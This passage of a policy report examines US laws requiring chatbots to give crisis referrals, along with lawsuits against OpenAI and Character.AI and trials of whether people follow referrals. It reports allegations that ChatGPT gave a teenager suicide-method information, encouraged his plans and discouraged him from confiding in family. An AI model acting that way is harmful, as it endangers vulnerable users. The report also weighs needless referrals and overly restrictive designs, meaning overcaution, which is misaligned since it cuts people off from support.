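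None of this shows that the laws directed companies' attention. The deaths and lawsuits that led to the laws also pressured companies directly, so chatbots might have improved in this area without any statute.

Comparisons with older audits can't settle the question either. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which 29 chatbots fell short when users expressed suicidal thoughts. Those results look much worse than the near-universal referrals of September 2026, but they aren't directly comparable because 24 of the 29 chatbots were mental health products and Nepal and colleagues tested general-purpose models. The 2025 RAND study, which PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds* also covers, used hypothetical questions instead of personal disclosures. Arnaiz-Rodriguez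 and colleagues graded replies to single messages on a five-point scale, which can't be converted into a referral rate or a measure of persistence. Transluce's comparison is better evidence of improvement because it tested older and newer models in the same kind of simulation, though it can't identify the cause.

Some of the laws taking effect in 2027 offer a better test because they extend the duty to eating disorders, which the laws of New York and California don't mention. Researchers could run the same conversations about eating disorders before and after those laws begin, alongside conversations about conditions that no state has named. If chatbots improved much more on eating disorders, the laws would be a likely reason. Researchers would also need to include users who talk about food but aren't ill, to check whether the chatbots had become more helpful or were just giving everyone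 a phone number.

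## Company records and lawsuits: how products changed

By September 2026, chatbots almost always gave a crisis referral when a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, as the state laws require. But companies were also responding to lawsuits, news stories and regulators' questions, which all came within about two years. The order of events rules out some explanations for the changes.

### The order of events

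In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her teenage son, Sewell Setzer. By May 2025, according to a company statement in Futurism, Character.AI had introduced a separate model for users under 18, a "parental insights" feature, and a pop-up that sometimes directed users to the national crisis line. No state had a referral duty in force at the time.

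OpenAI announced several changes soon after Matthew and Maria Raine sued it on August 26, 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that within a week of the suit, OpenAI had promised new safeguards by the end of the year. OpenAI launched parental controls on September 29, according to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025). It described a retrained GPT-5 in October, before New York's duty took effect in November.

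On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November, citing news reports and questions from regulators.

| When | Company | Change | Kind of response | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By May 2025 | Character.AI | Crisis pop-up; separate model for minors | Crisis banner; limits for minors | Garcia's lawsuit |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Alerts to parents | Third-party notification | The Raines' lawsuit; FTC orders |
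| October 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 retrained with clinicians' help | Better care | The same, with New York's duty a month away |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended chats for minors | Exclusion of minors | Lawsuits; regulators; New York's duty |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | Published a description of its classifier and banner | Crisis banner | New York's duty in force, California's about to begin |
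| By February 2026 | Google | Gemini gives crisis resources and stops when risk is very likely | Referral that ends the conversation | FTC orders; both duties in force |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Promised to strengthen looser criteria for reporting threats of violence | Referral to police | A mass shooting in Canada |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Trusted Contact; notes on earlier warning signs | Third-party notification; better detection | At least twelve lawsuits; both duties in force |
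| By May 2026 | Meta | Alerts to parents about repeated self-harm searches on Instagram | Third-party notification | FTC orders; states' claims about teenagers |

The dates for Google and Meta are when someone described the feature, so either company may have introduced it earlier. The information on Meta comes from The Verge (2026) and is about Instagram searches, not chatbot conversations.

Crisis referrals are older than any of these changes. In its published rules for its models, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT in May 2024 to provide crisis resources "when applicable", 18 months before New York required them. The laws did not introduce referrals, though they may have made them more reliable.

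Even the lawsuits may have caused less of the change than the dates suggest. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, in which it wrote that it was already working on how its models responded to mental health emergencies. Retraining a model with clinicians takes months, so OpenAI had probably started before the suit. The suit may have affected how quickly OpenAI finished and how much it told the public.

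### What the Raines say ChatGPT should have done

In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), the Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected the danger and that the company did not act.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The last image he uploaded showed clear danger but scored 0%. A company that checked each message separately and responded only to scores above 90% would have responded 23 times and still missed that image. Considering the whole record would have given the company months of warning.

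The Raines blame changes in OpenAI's rules. In July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that." In May 2024, OpenAI instead told it to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from the list of prohibited content to a section on taking extra care, but still barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

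The complaint describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, which is probably too broad a reading. The guidelines prohibited content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't clearly cover a user who says they feel hopeless. The later rule against quitting the conversation is close to what Saltz and Leibowicz recommend. A chatbot can keep talking to a suicidal user without giving them dangerous information. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT's worst failure was what it told Adam, not that it kept talking to him.

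The Raines want a court to order several changes to ChatGPT:

- automatic endings for conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm
- refusals of questions about methods that users cannot get around
- mandatory reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal ideation
- age checks and parental consent for minors
- warnings about psychological dependency
- quarterly audits by an independent monitor

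Refusing to provide methods would have little effect on someone who only wants to talk, but ending the conversation would affect them more. In some passages, the Raines ask for conversations to end whenever self-harm comes up, which would also affect the woman who wrote that she didn't want to be here much longer. Ending her conversation would count as over-triggering if no person took over.

Addressing another of their criticisms could improve care. They say OpenAI told ChatGPT to assume users had good intentions and not to ask them what they meant. A model following that rule could not ask the woman whether "here" meant the city or her life.

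OpenAI has not followed the Raines' main proposal. The Raines object in their complaint that the company never restored its old refusal rule, and in tests by Nepal and colleagues, OpenAI's models still kept talking to simulated users in crisis. The company improved ChatGPT's replies and added ways to alert other people instead of having it end conversations. Fear of lawsuits does not seem to have pushed OpenAI toward the most defensive design available.

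### OpenAI's reply, and where the case stands

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", according to Claims Journal (2025). It also said that he had told ChatGPT he repeatedly asked people for help and was ignored. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied causing his death and pointed to suicidal thoughts that began years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family quoted only selected parts of his chats.

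If both sides' figures are right, Adam received more than 100 referrals while the same product was giving him dangerous replies. If California's reporting rule had applied and those referrals had counted as notifications, his conversations alone could have added more than 100 to OpenAI's annual total, but a regulator could not have learned of the dangerous replies from that total.

The referrals help OpenAI defend itself, which gives companies a reason to issue more of them. But they did not prevent the lawsuit, and the Raines argue that the hotline messages created "a false impression of safety". No jury has decided between these arguments, so a company that relies on banners alone is taking a legal risk.

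OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. This defense fits badly with a referral duty, which works only if users say they are in danger. People may say less if they think doing so breaks the rules.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined the Raines' case with eleven others in February 2026 and paused all twelve until the state assigned a judge to manage them. OpenAI supported combining the cases, while the Raines opposed it. The order didn't address whether ChatGPT was defective. In April a federal judge declined to pause a separate suit over two deaths, reasoning that the state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death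 suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

In June, Washenko (2026, *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*) reported on another parent who sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had not done enough to prevent their child's suicide. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three new suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of the states' claims resemble those Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media.

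### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia's claims focused more on who was using the product. According to Tech Policy Press, her suit alleged that Character.AI had deliberately targeted children and failed to take reasonable care to protect them. Character.AI responded first by making its chatbot safer for teenagers and then by keeping them out.

Character.AI and Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument, saying the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech (Brittain, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025). She allowed claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability to proceed, but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and all claims against Google's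 parent company, Alphabet (MLex, *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide*, 2025).

At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the chatbot was defective or that it caused Setzer's death. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman, a law professor, warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. Goldman also thought such lawsuits might eventually destroy the AI industry.

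The ruling also kept Google in the case as a supplier. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Garcia alleged Google had given Character.AI access to its computing infrastructure and helped build its models into the app, and that Conway found this enough to proceed. Google replied that it had not designed or managed the app. If suppliers can be liable, they have a reason to act as Shavell's gatekeepers by refusing to work with companion apps or demanding safeguards first.

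The companies settled in January 2026, according to a CNN report cited in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The settlement spared the family a trial, but it left no court ruling on which safeguards would have been enough. Other companies still have to guess, and in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, this kind of uncertainty leads companies to give up useful activities as well as harmful ones.

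Character.AI's ban on minors fits that account, though the referral duties explain it less well. New York's and California's duties also protect adults, so after the ban the company still had to detect adult users in crisis and refer them to help. The ban reduced its contact with minors, whose deaths had led to the most damaging lawsuits. The company probably banned them mainly to avoid liability and public criticism.

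Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that excluded teenagers may move to chatbot apps with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, which illustrates Shavell's point that lawsuits are a weak deterrent for a company that cannot pay.

### Why nobody sues over a needless referral

A family suing over a death can usually identify the victim, the conversation and the loss. According to the Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, California product liability law lets the family prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits.

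A user who received a hotline number she didn't need would struggle to bring a comparable claim. She has probably lost a few seconds and perhaps some trust in the product, and an unnecessary banner doesn't violate California's chatbot statute. If a company sent a million needless referrals in a year and each did one dollar's worth of harm, the total harm would be a million dollars, but no user would hire a lawyer to recover one dollar.

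The harm from false alarms can still matter in court, but only as a defense. When a jury weighs a design's risks against its benefits, a company could argue that the stricter design a family proposes would cut off thousands of people seeking support. The company would need evidence of how often its safeguards respond to people who are not in crisis, so it has a reason to measure false alarms even if no law requires it.

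Users have stronger grounds to sue when a company reports them to others. If a mistaken alert revealed a private matter to a relative or brought police to a user's home, the user could point to a specific disclosure and harm. Trusted Contact reduces this risk because adults choose their own contact.

Customers can also complain or leave. *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"* (Belanger, 2025) reports that adult users objected to the changes OpenAI made in September 2025. On October 14, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, which made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without such problems. He said OpenAI could now safely relax most of the restrictions.

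California's governor had signed SB 243 the day before Altman's post, and New York's duty was weeks from taking effect. The timing of Altman's promise to reduce restrictions would be odd if OpenAI's main response to the new laws had been to add them. The post also suggests that C in the threshold rule, the company's own cost of a needless referral, is not close to zero for restrictions that annoy many customers, though it may be close to zero for a small banner. Altman did not say that OpenAI would relax its crisis referrals, and much of the post was about giving ChatGPT a more humanlike personality.

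### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's replies by writing example answers and rating the safety of real ones. It used automated graders to test the result on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. A reply passed if it complied with OpenAI's written policy.

| Subject | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | Share of failures eliminated |
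|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 94% |

OpenAI tested its model on conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate on suicide and self-harm is higher than users would normally experience. The company estimated that in actual use, replies on this subject that fell short of its policy had become 65% less common. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm in the new model.

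The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 91% therefore means the model usually follows OpenAI's policy, but an individual clinician might still object to many of the replies that passed.

ChatGPT improved most on subjects that New York's and California's referral clauses don't mention, which counts against the idea that OpenAI improved it mainly to satisfy those clauses. But ChatGPT had more room to improve on psychosis and emotional reliance, which OpenAI was only then adding to its standard safety tests. News reports about users' delusions may also have drawn the company's attention to these subjects.

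Tests of single messages can miss serious failures. The Raines point out that GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with one question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

A later change addresses warning signs that appear in separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. If the woman had mentioned in one chat that she felt like a burden, ChatGPT could consider that when she later wrote that she was tired. OpenAI says the notes increased safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 39% in tests spanning several conversations. It doesn't give the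 starting rate, so the rise could be from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%.

OpenAI also checked whether the notes made ordinary chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. This is the closest OpenAI comes in these posts to measuring needless caution, but the check doesn't show how many people received a hotline number they didn't need, and false alarms are least likely in everyday chats. A better test would use novelists writing about suicide, people asking how to help a friend, and people who are merely tired of their jobs.

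### Telling the police: Tumbler Ridge

The strongest pressure to notify outsiders came from a case of violence against others. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account for possible violent activity. After staff reviewed it, the company banned the user but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before dying by suicide, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

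OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a police referral at the time. About a dozen employees had looked at the case and some wanted to call the police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson represents the Raines, so it has an interest in presenting OpenAI as negligent. The firm also notes OpenAI's argument that referring users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

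In the letter, OpenAI says its criteria are now more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss a target, a means and a time before the company considers a referral, and OpenAI says it would report the same account if it found it today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, periodic reviews of its detection thresholds, and more local helplines for people in distress.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts several months earlier, so the shooting may not have caused the main change, but it clearly increased the pressure on OpenAI. The Canadian government reconvened an expert panel on online harms and threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its practices, according to The Logic. The government later proposed Bill C-34, which would create a duty to take emergency measures in a crisis.

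The case is a clear example of a missed referral, but one case isn't enough to determine the best threshold for reporting users. People remember the account linked to a massacre, but OpenAI has not said how many similar accounts it banned whose users never hurt anyone. If it had banned 1,000 such users and one became violent, reporting them all would have sent police to 999 people who did not. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on what the police would do and how they would treat people.

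Banning the user didn't remove the danger either. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the same person had opened a second account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. A company that closes suicidal users' accounts would have the same problem, because it would lose track of them without connecting them to anyone.

These changes concern violence toward others. For teenagers at risk of suicide, OpenAI had begun in September 2025 to plan an exception to its policy against referring users to the police.

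### Telling a parent or a friend

When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said it would alert parents if trained reviewers saw signs of acute distress in a teenager's conversations. Parents can opt out. The company acknowledged that some alerts would be false alarms but said it was "better to act". It was also working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if a teenager's life were in danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

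OpenAI therefore openly accepts some false alarms, and human review limits how many reach parents. It doesn't say what share of its alerts are mistaken. The Raines wrote in October that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's description, but the alerts require a linked account and signs of acute distress, so many such conversations would not trigger one.

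Adults must opt in to notification, and those who most need it may be the least likely to do so. Before her death, Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to a therapist, her parents or her best friend (Chatterjee, 2026, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*). The Trusted Contact feature didn't exist yet, and it would have helped only if Rottenberg had named someone who accepted within a week. Someone hiding suicidal thoughts may not want to do that, but they might sign up during a better period and leave the feature on.

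If ChatGPT had been required to notify someone, a parent or friend might have learned of the danger in time. But Rottenberg might then have told the chatbot nothing, and no one would have known. An ordinary referral would also have been of limited use, because Rottenberg already had a therapist. ChatGPT might have helped more by asking what made it hard to tell the therapist, which the chatbots studied by Nepal and colleagues almost never did.

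### What came from the laws

Few of these changes can be traced to a state's referral duty. The main companies were already making referrals, OpenAI introduced parental alerts and retrained its model before the first duty took effect, and Trusted Contact goes beyond what New York and California require. Companies may have acted early because they expected the laws. California legislators were considering SB 243 by March 2025. But OpenAI's announcements followed the Raines' lawsuit much more closely than they followed any step in the legislature.

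The laws are a more likely cause of changes that no plaintiff or journalist was demanding, such as counting crisis notifications for a state office, which companies had little other reason to do. The laws may also make it harder to remove safeguards after public attention fades. The dates above can't show whether they do, because the pressure on companies hasn't eased.

Comparing states can hide a law's effect because companies usually offer the same chatbot nationwide. If OpenAI changed ChatGPT everywhere to comply with California's law, users in California and Virginia would see the same replies, and the law would appear to have had no effect.

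Comparing products is more promising because the laws and the lawsuits have affected different ones. The definition in New York's law probably exempts ChatGPT, which plaintiffs have sued over many times, but it covers many small companion apps, even if nobody has sued over them.

| | Often sued | Rarely sued |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by New York's duty | Large companion apps | Small companion apps |
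| Probably exempt | ChatGPT | Small productivity assistants |

Researchers could estimate the law's effect from the products in the right-hand column:

Effect of the law = (change in covered products) − (change in exempt products)

Suppose that after a duty begins, the share of conversations with an appropriate referral rises from 40% to 75% in small companion apps and from 40% to 55% in small exempt assistants. The law's estimated effect is 35 − 15 = 20 percentage points. The other 15 points come from changes that affected both groups, such as better models. The estimate is reliable only if the two groups would otherwise have improved equally, which is uncertain because people use them for different purposes. Many small apps also license models from the large companies, so a lawsuit against OpenAI could improve apps whose makers haven't been sued.

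Researchers can no longer collect data from before the New York and California laws took effect, unless someone saved conversations from 2025. Nine more states' laws take effect in 2027, so researchers could still test small apps now. But they will have to account for new lawsuits. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are among the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026, months before their own chatbot laws take effect.

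The lawsuits may eventually provide better evidence of companies' motives than any comparison, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. These might show whether engineers lowered a threshold because of a statute, a lawsuit or a clinician's advice. Meanwhile, litigation makes companies more secretive. Saltz and Leibowicz found that AI companies are developing their responses to suicide risk largely in isolation, partly because legal concerns limit what they share with each other.

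## Trials of whether people follow a referral

A chatbot company can count the crisis referrals it shows, but it usually can't see whether anyone acts on them. Researchers have studied this in trials on a search engine, a peer-support app and a helpline's website. Most of the trials measured clicks or whether people said they had contacted a service. None tested whether a referral made anyone less distressed or less suicidal.

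### Advertisements in search results

Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023), in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, studied an advertisement for the US national suicide hotline. For 16 days in 2019, Google could show it to people who searched for any of 28 suicide-related terms or similar ones. The ad appeared 16,505 times and drew 664 clicks (4.0% of appearances), which led to 101 calls (0.61% of appearances) at a cost of $13.57 per call.

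More than 0.61% of people may have called, because some probably saw the ad more than once. But there was no comparison group, so some callers might have phoned without seeing the ad. Google probably also showed its own hotline banner above many of the same results, though the researchers couldn't tell when. Some callers may have ignored the banner, then clicked an ad for the same number.

A second campaign, in Australia in 2022, was the only one to use random assignment, but it didn't compare showing an ad with showing none. Google randomly sent people who clicked the ad to either a general support page or one designed for their age group. Among people who had searched for less explicit terms, such as "feeling so alone", 23.9% of clicks to the general page led to engagement, compared with 20.3% for the age-specific page. Engagement included downloading a file or staying on the site for more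 than two minutes, so the campaign's 1,419 engagements don't show how many people sought help.

The wording of the ad seemed to matter more than the design of the page. *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement* (Onie, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) compared the Australian ads, which offered "support", with later ones that mentioned suicide. Mentioning suicide raised engagement from 1.10% to 2.13% of showings when people had searched in explicit terms, such as "I want to die", but cut it from 1.12% to 0.59% when they had searched for things like loneliness or debt.

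The two sets of ads ran five months apart, so something other than the wording could explain the difference. The published rates also imply only about 19 engagements among explicit searchers who saw the ads that mentioned suicide. If the pattern is real, though, a company that lowers its detection threshold will show more suicide banners to people who write vaguely, like the woman who didn't want to be here much longer, and these may be the people the word "suicide" puts off.

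### Asking why people won't call

The best-known trial took place on Koko, an app where users post about their problems and other users reply. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether answering people's objections makes them more likely to follow a referral. Morris co-founded Koko, so he had an interest in the result.

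Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two groups in 2017. Its classifiers and moderators later identified 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis, and all of these users received a list of crisis services. The control group received only the list. The app also asked the treatment group, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Users who gave any answer other than "very likely" saw a menu of common objections and could tap one to read a short reply. Among the treatment users who later answered the follow-up survey, 21.8% had said "very likely".

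| Objection | Share of reluctant users who chose it |
|---|---|
| Just want to chat | 53.1% |
| Don't want the police called | 42.5% |
| Thoughts are too intense | 30.7% |
| Don't trust professionals | 19.7% |
| Don't have a phone | 13.7% |

About 11 hours later, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had tried one of the services. At that rate, the app would have to question about 11 people for one more to seek help. But only 652 of the 1,580 users answered the follow-up survey. Counting everyone who didn't answer as not having sought help lowers the figures to 20.5% and 16.1%, which means the app would have to question about 23 people for one more to seek help.

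Very few users said they had phoned anyone. Among those who answered, 5.2% of the treatment group and 4.6% of the control group named a suicide hotline, while 18.5% and 14.4% named a text line. Many others didn't say which service they had used. Some people who would text a service may therefore not contact one if a referral offers only a phone number.

Another result casts some doubt on what users reported. About a sixth of those flagged told Koko they weren't in crisis, yet 40.7% of the people in this group who answered the survey said they had used a crisis service, almost the same rate as among other respondents. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some had denied a real crisis, perhaps because they feared the police. Users in general may also have said yes to please the app, or counted opening a link as trying a service. Such exaggeration would inflate the figures for both the treatment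 and control groups, but it would explain the gap between them only if the treatment group exaggerated more.

The trial also can't show which part of the treatment worked. Users who explored more objections were no more likely to seek help, and no particular objection was linked to a better result. Asking users about their intentions may have had an effect by itself.

### Attempts to repeat the result

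A Dutch trial came close to separating the effect of asking people why they don't want to talk to a counselor from the effect of responding to their reasons. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people who had taken an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the national helpline. They randomly assigned 1,222 participants with severe suicidal thoughts who were not very likely to contact the helpline to one of two groups. Everyone had to choose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counselor. One group then read a message about that reason, with quotations from counselors and from someone who had sought help. The other group read general advice.

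Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those given the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those given the general advice. The margin of error includes a gain of up to about four percentage points, but not the nine-point gain found in Koko's survey. The tailored message did raise how likely people said they were to contact the helpline later, from 2.55 to 2.78 on a five-point scale, but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody knows whether they contacted it.

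The results of the two trials can both be correct. Koko questioned only its treatment group, whereas the Dutch researchers questioned everyone and varied only the reply. If the question itself produces most of the effect, we would expect a difference between groups in Koko's trial but not in the Dutch one. The trials also measured different outcomes, one an immediate click and the other help that people reported hours later.

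The placement of the helpline button may have mattered more than either message. Ordinarily, fewer than 10% of people who take the Dutch test go on to the helpline's contact page. In the trial, about a third did, even though the researchers had excluded those most likely to make contact. The trial's last screen made people choose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". Study volunteers may be unusually cooperative, but a company could test this design cheaply.

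Later studies of similar tools have had mixed results. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (2023), by Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, including Morris, was a randomized test of a single-session intervention (a brief self-help program completed in one sitting) embedded in social media. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (2024), Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues write that a second trial of a brief automated tool also increased reported use of crisis services, but their own results were much less encouraging.

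One study tested a version of Koko's tool built for people who face repeated crises. It followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks. Participants answered up to six surveys a day, and the tool appeared whenever they rated their suicidal intent above 1 out of 10. It appeared 221 times to 36 people, who responded to it 87% of the time. None of them reported using a crisis service afterward. Their most common reasons for not using one were that the services wouldn't help, that they wanted to handle things alone, or that calling took too much time or effort.

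Coppersmith and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't tell whether the tool had any effect. They had also lowered the trigger from a rating above 3 to get more feedback, so many participants may not have needed to call. But the study still shows why engagement shouldn't be treated as success. The response rate was 87%, yet nobody reached help. A company that reported only the response rate to its crisis feature would seem to have solved the problem.

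### Intentions, behavior and help negation

Research on help-seeking in general has found the same gap between what people say and what they do. *A systematic review of help-seeking interventions* (Gulliver, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012) covered randomized trials of programs for depression, anxiety and distress. Teaching people about mental health improved their attitudes toward seeking help but not their behavior, according to the summary of the review in *Interventions to improve children's access to mental health care*.

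A school program in *Addressing help-seeking, stigma and risk factors for suicidality in secondary schools* had a similar result. At the later follow-up, students who had taken part were more likely than others to say they would seek professional help, mainly because the other students' intentions had declined. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many had received it.

These findings may be too pessimistic for chatbots, because they come from classrooms, where most people don't need help. *Interventions to improve children's access to mental health care* also cites a review by Xu and colleagues in which interventions increased the use of professional help among people who were ill or at risk, though not among the general public. An accurate detector would direct a chatbot's referrals to the people most likely to benefit, but one with many false alarms would also send them to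 many people who don't need help.

People at the greatest risk may be the least willing to accept help, a pattern researchers call help negation. In *The impact of attitudes as a mediator*, people who were currently injuring themselves had lower intentions to seek help than those who had stopped or had never done so. This could mean that distress makes people withdraw, or that people willing to seek help are more likely to recover. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that suicidal thoughts could cause this pattern by impairing problem-solving and making avoidance seem like the best option.

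The online trials only partly support this idea. In the first Australian ad campaign, explicit searchers clicked less often than people with vaguer searches (3.5% compared with 5.1%). *Using Google Search Ads to Promote Lethal Means Safety in Military Veterans* also reports the poorest engagement among people whose searches expressed suicidal thoughts. But in Australia, the explicit searchers who did click were more likely to use the page, so total engagement was almost identical in the two groups, at about 1.1% of the times the ads were shown.

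On Koko, users with suicidal thoughts were as likely as others to say they would use the services. Severity didn't predict who clicked through to the Dutch helpline either, although everyone in that trial had severe thoughts, which makes a difference harder to detect. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a high-risk user won't follow a referral. Users at every level of risk often refuse at first, and Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots rarely ask them why.

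### What a call achieves

Following a referral is worthwhile only if the service helps. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) describes research in which counselors on the US line, now called 988, asked callers the same questions at the start and end of a call. Callers were significantly less distressed and less suicidal by the end. But the research had no control group, and people often call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better without the call.

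Evidence on text lines is similar. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these services reduce young people's distress in the short term, but that there is too little evidence to say whether they reduce suicidal thoughts or behavior. The researchers work for Crisis Text Line, which makes their admission that evidence is lacking more credible.

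A crisis line may also lead to longer-term care. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* covers a study of 376 callers in which 44% of the suicidal or distressed callers whom counselors referred went on to use mental health care. Callers with health insurance were more likely to do so. If the 44% rate applied to the US search ad, 10,000 showings would produce about 61 calls and fewer than 30 callers would reach further care, which may still be worthwhile because a banner costs little.

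Calling carries some risk too. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) criticizes hotlines for their links to the police and treats forced hospitalization as a possible outcome of a call. The group runs its own crisis line and argues for a different model. Koko told worried users that such interventions occur in less than 1% of cases. That figure may reassure most people, but the chance is probably higher for someone who tells a counselor they are about to act.

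Whether 988 could absorb many more referrals depends largely on how many people follow them. The network has more than 200 centers, according to *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025). In the earlier example, the first detector flagged 21,395 of a million users. If chatbots with a combined 100 million weekly users in the US all used that detector, they would show a banner to about 2.1 million people each week. If 0.61% of those people called, as with the search ad, each center would receive an average of about nine extra calls a day. If 2% called, roughly the share of all flagged Koko users who reported phoning a hotline, the average would be about 31.

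If the people flagged by mistake in that example called as readily as the people at risk, more than nine in ten of the extra calls would come from people who didn't need a crisis line. Someone who saw a banner after a remark about quitting a job seems unlikely to call as readily, but Koko's results are a reason to check.

### Wording compared with presence

| Study | What the researchers compared | Clicks or other engagement | Contact with a service |
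|---|---|---|---|
| Onie and colleagues, US | Nothing; one ad | 4.0% of showings | 0.61% of showings led to a call |
| Onie and colleagues, Australia | General page or page for an age group | 23.9% or 20.3% of clicks, for less explicit searches | Not reported separately |
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | Referral alone or with answers to objections | Not the main outcome | 39.8% or 48.9% of those who answered, by their own account |
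| Van der Burgt and colleagues | General advice or tailored message | 35.7% or 33.1% | Not measured |
| Coppersmith and colleagues | Nothing; one tool | 87% of the times it appeared | None reported |

None of these studies compared a referral with no referral. The only estimate of the effect of showing one comes from a US news report, cited by Onie and colleagues, that search banners increased calls to the hotline by 10% in some instances. Showing a referral, as the laws require, therefore has less experimental support than the refinements that the laws leave out.

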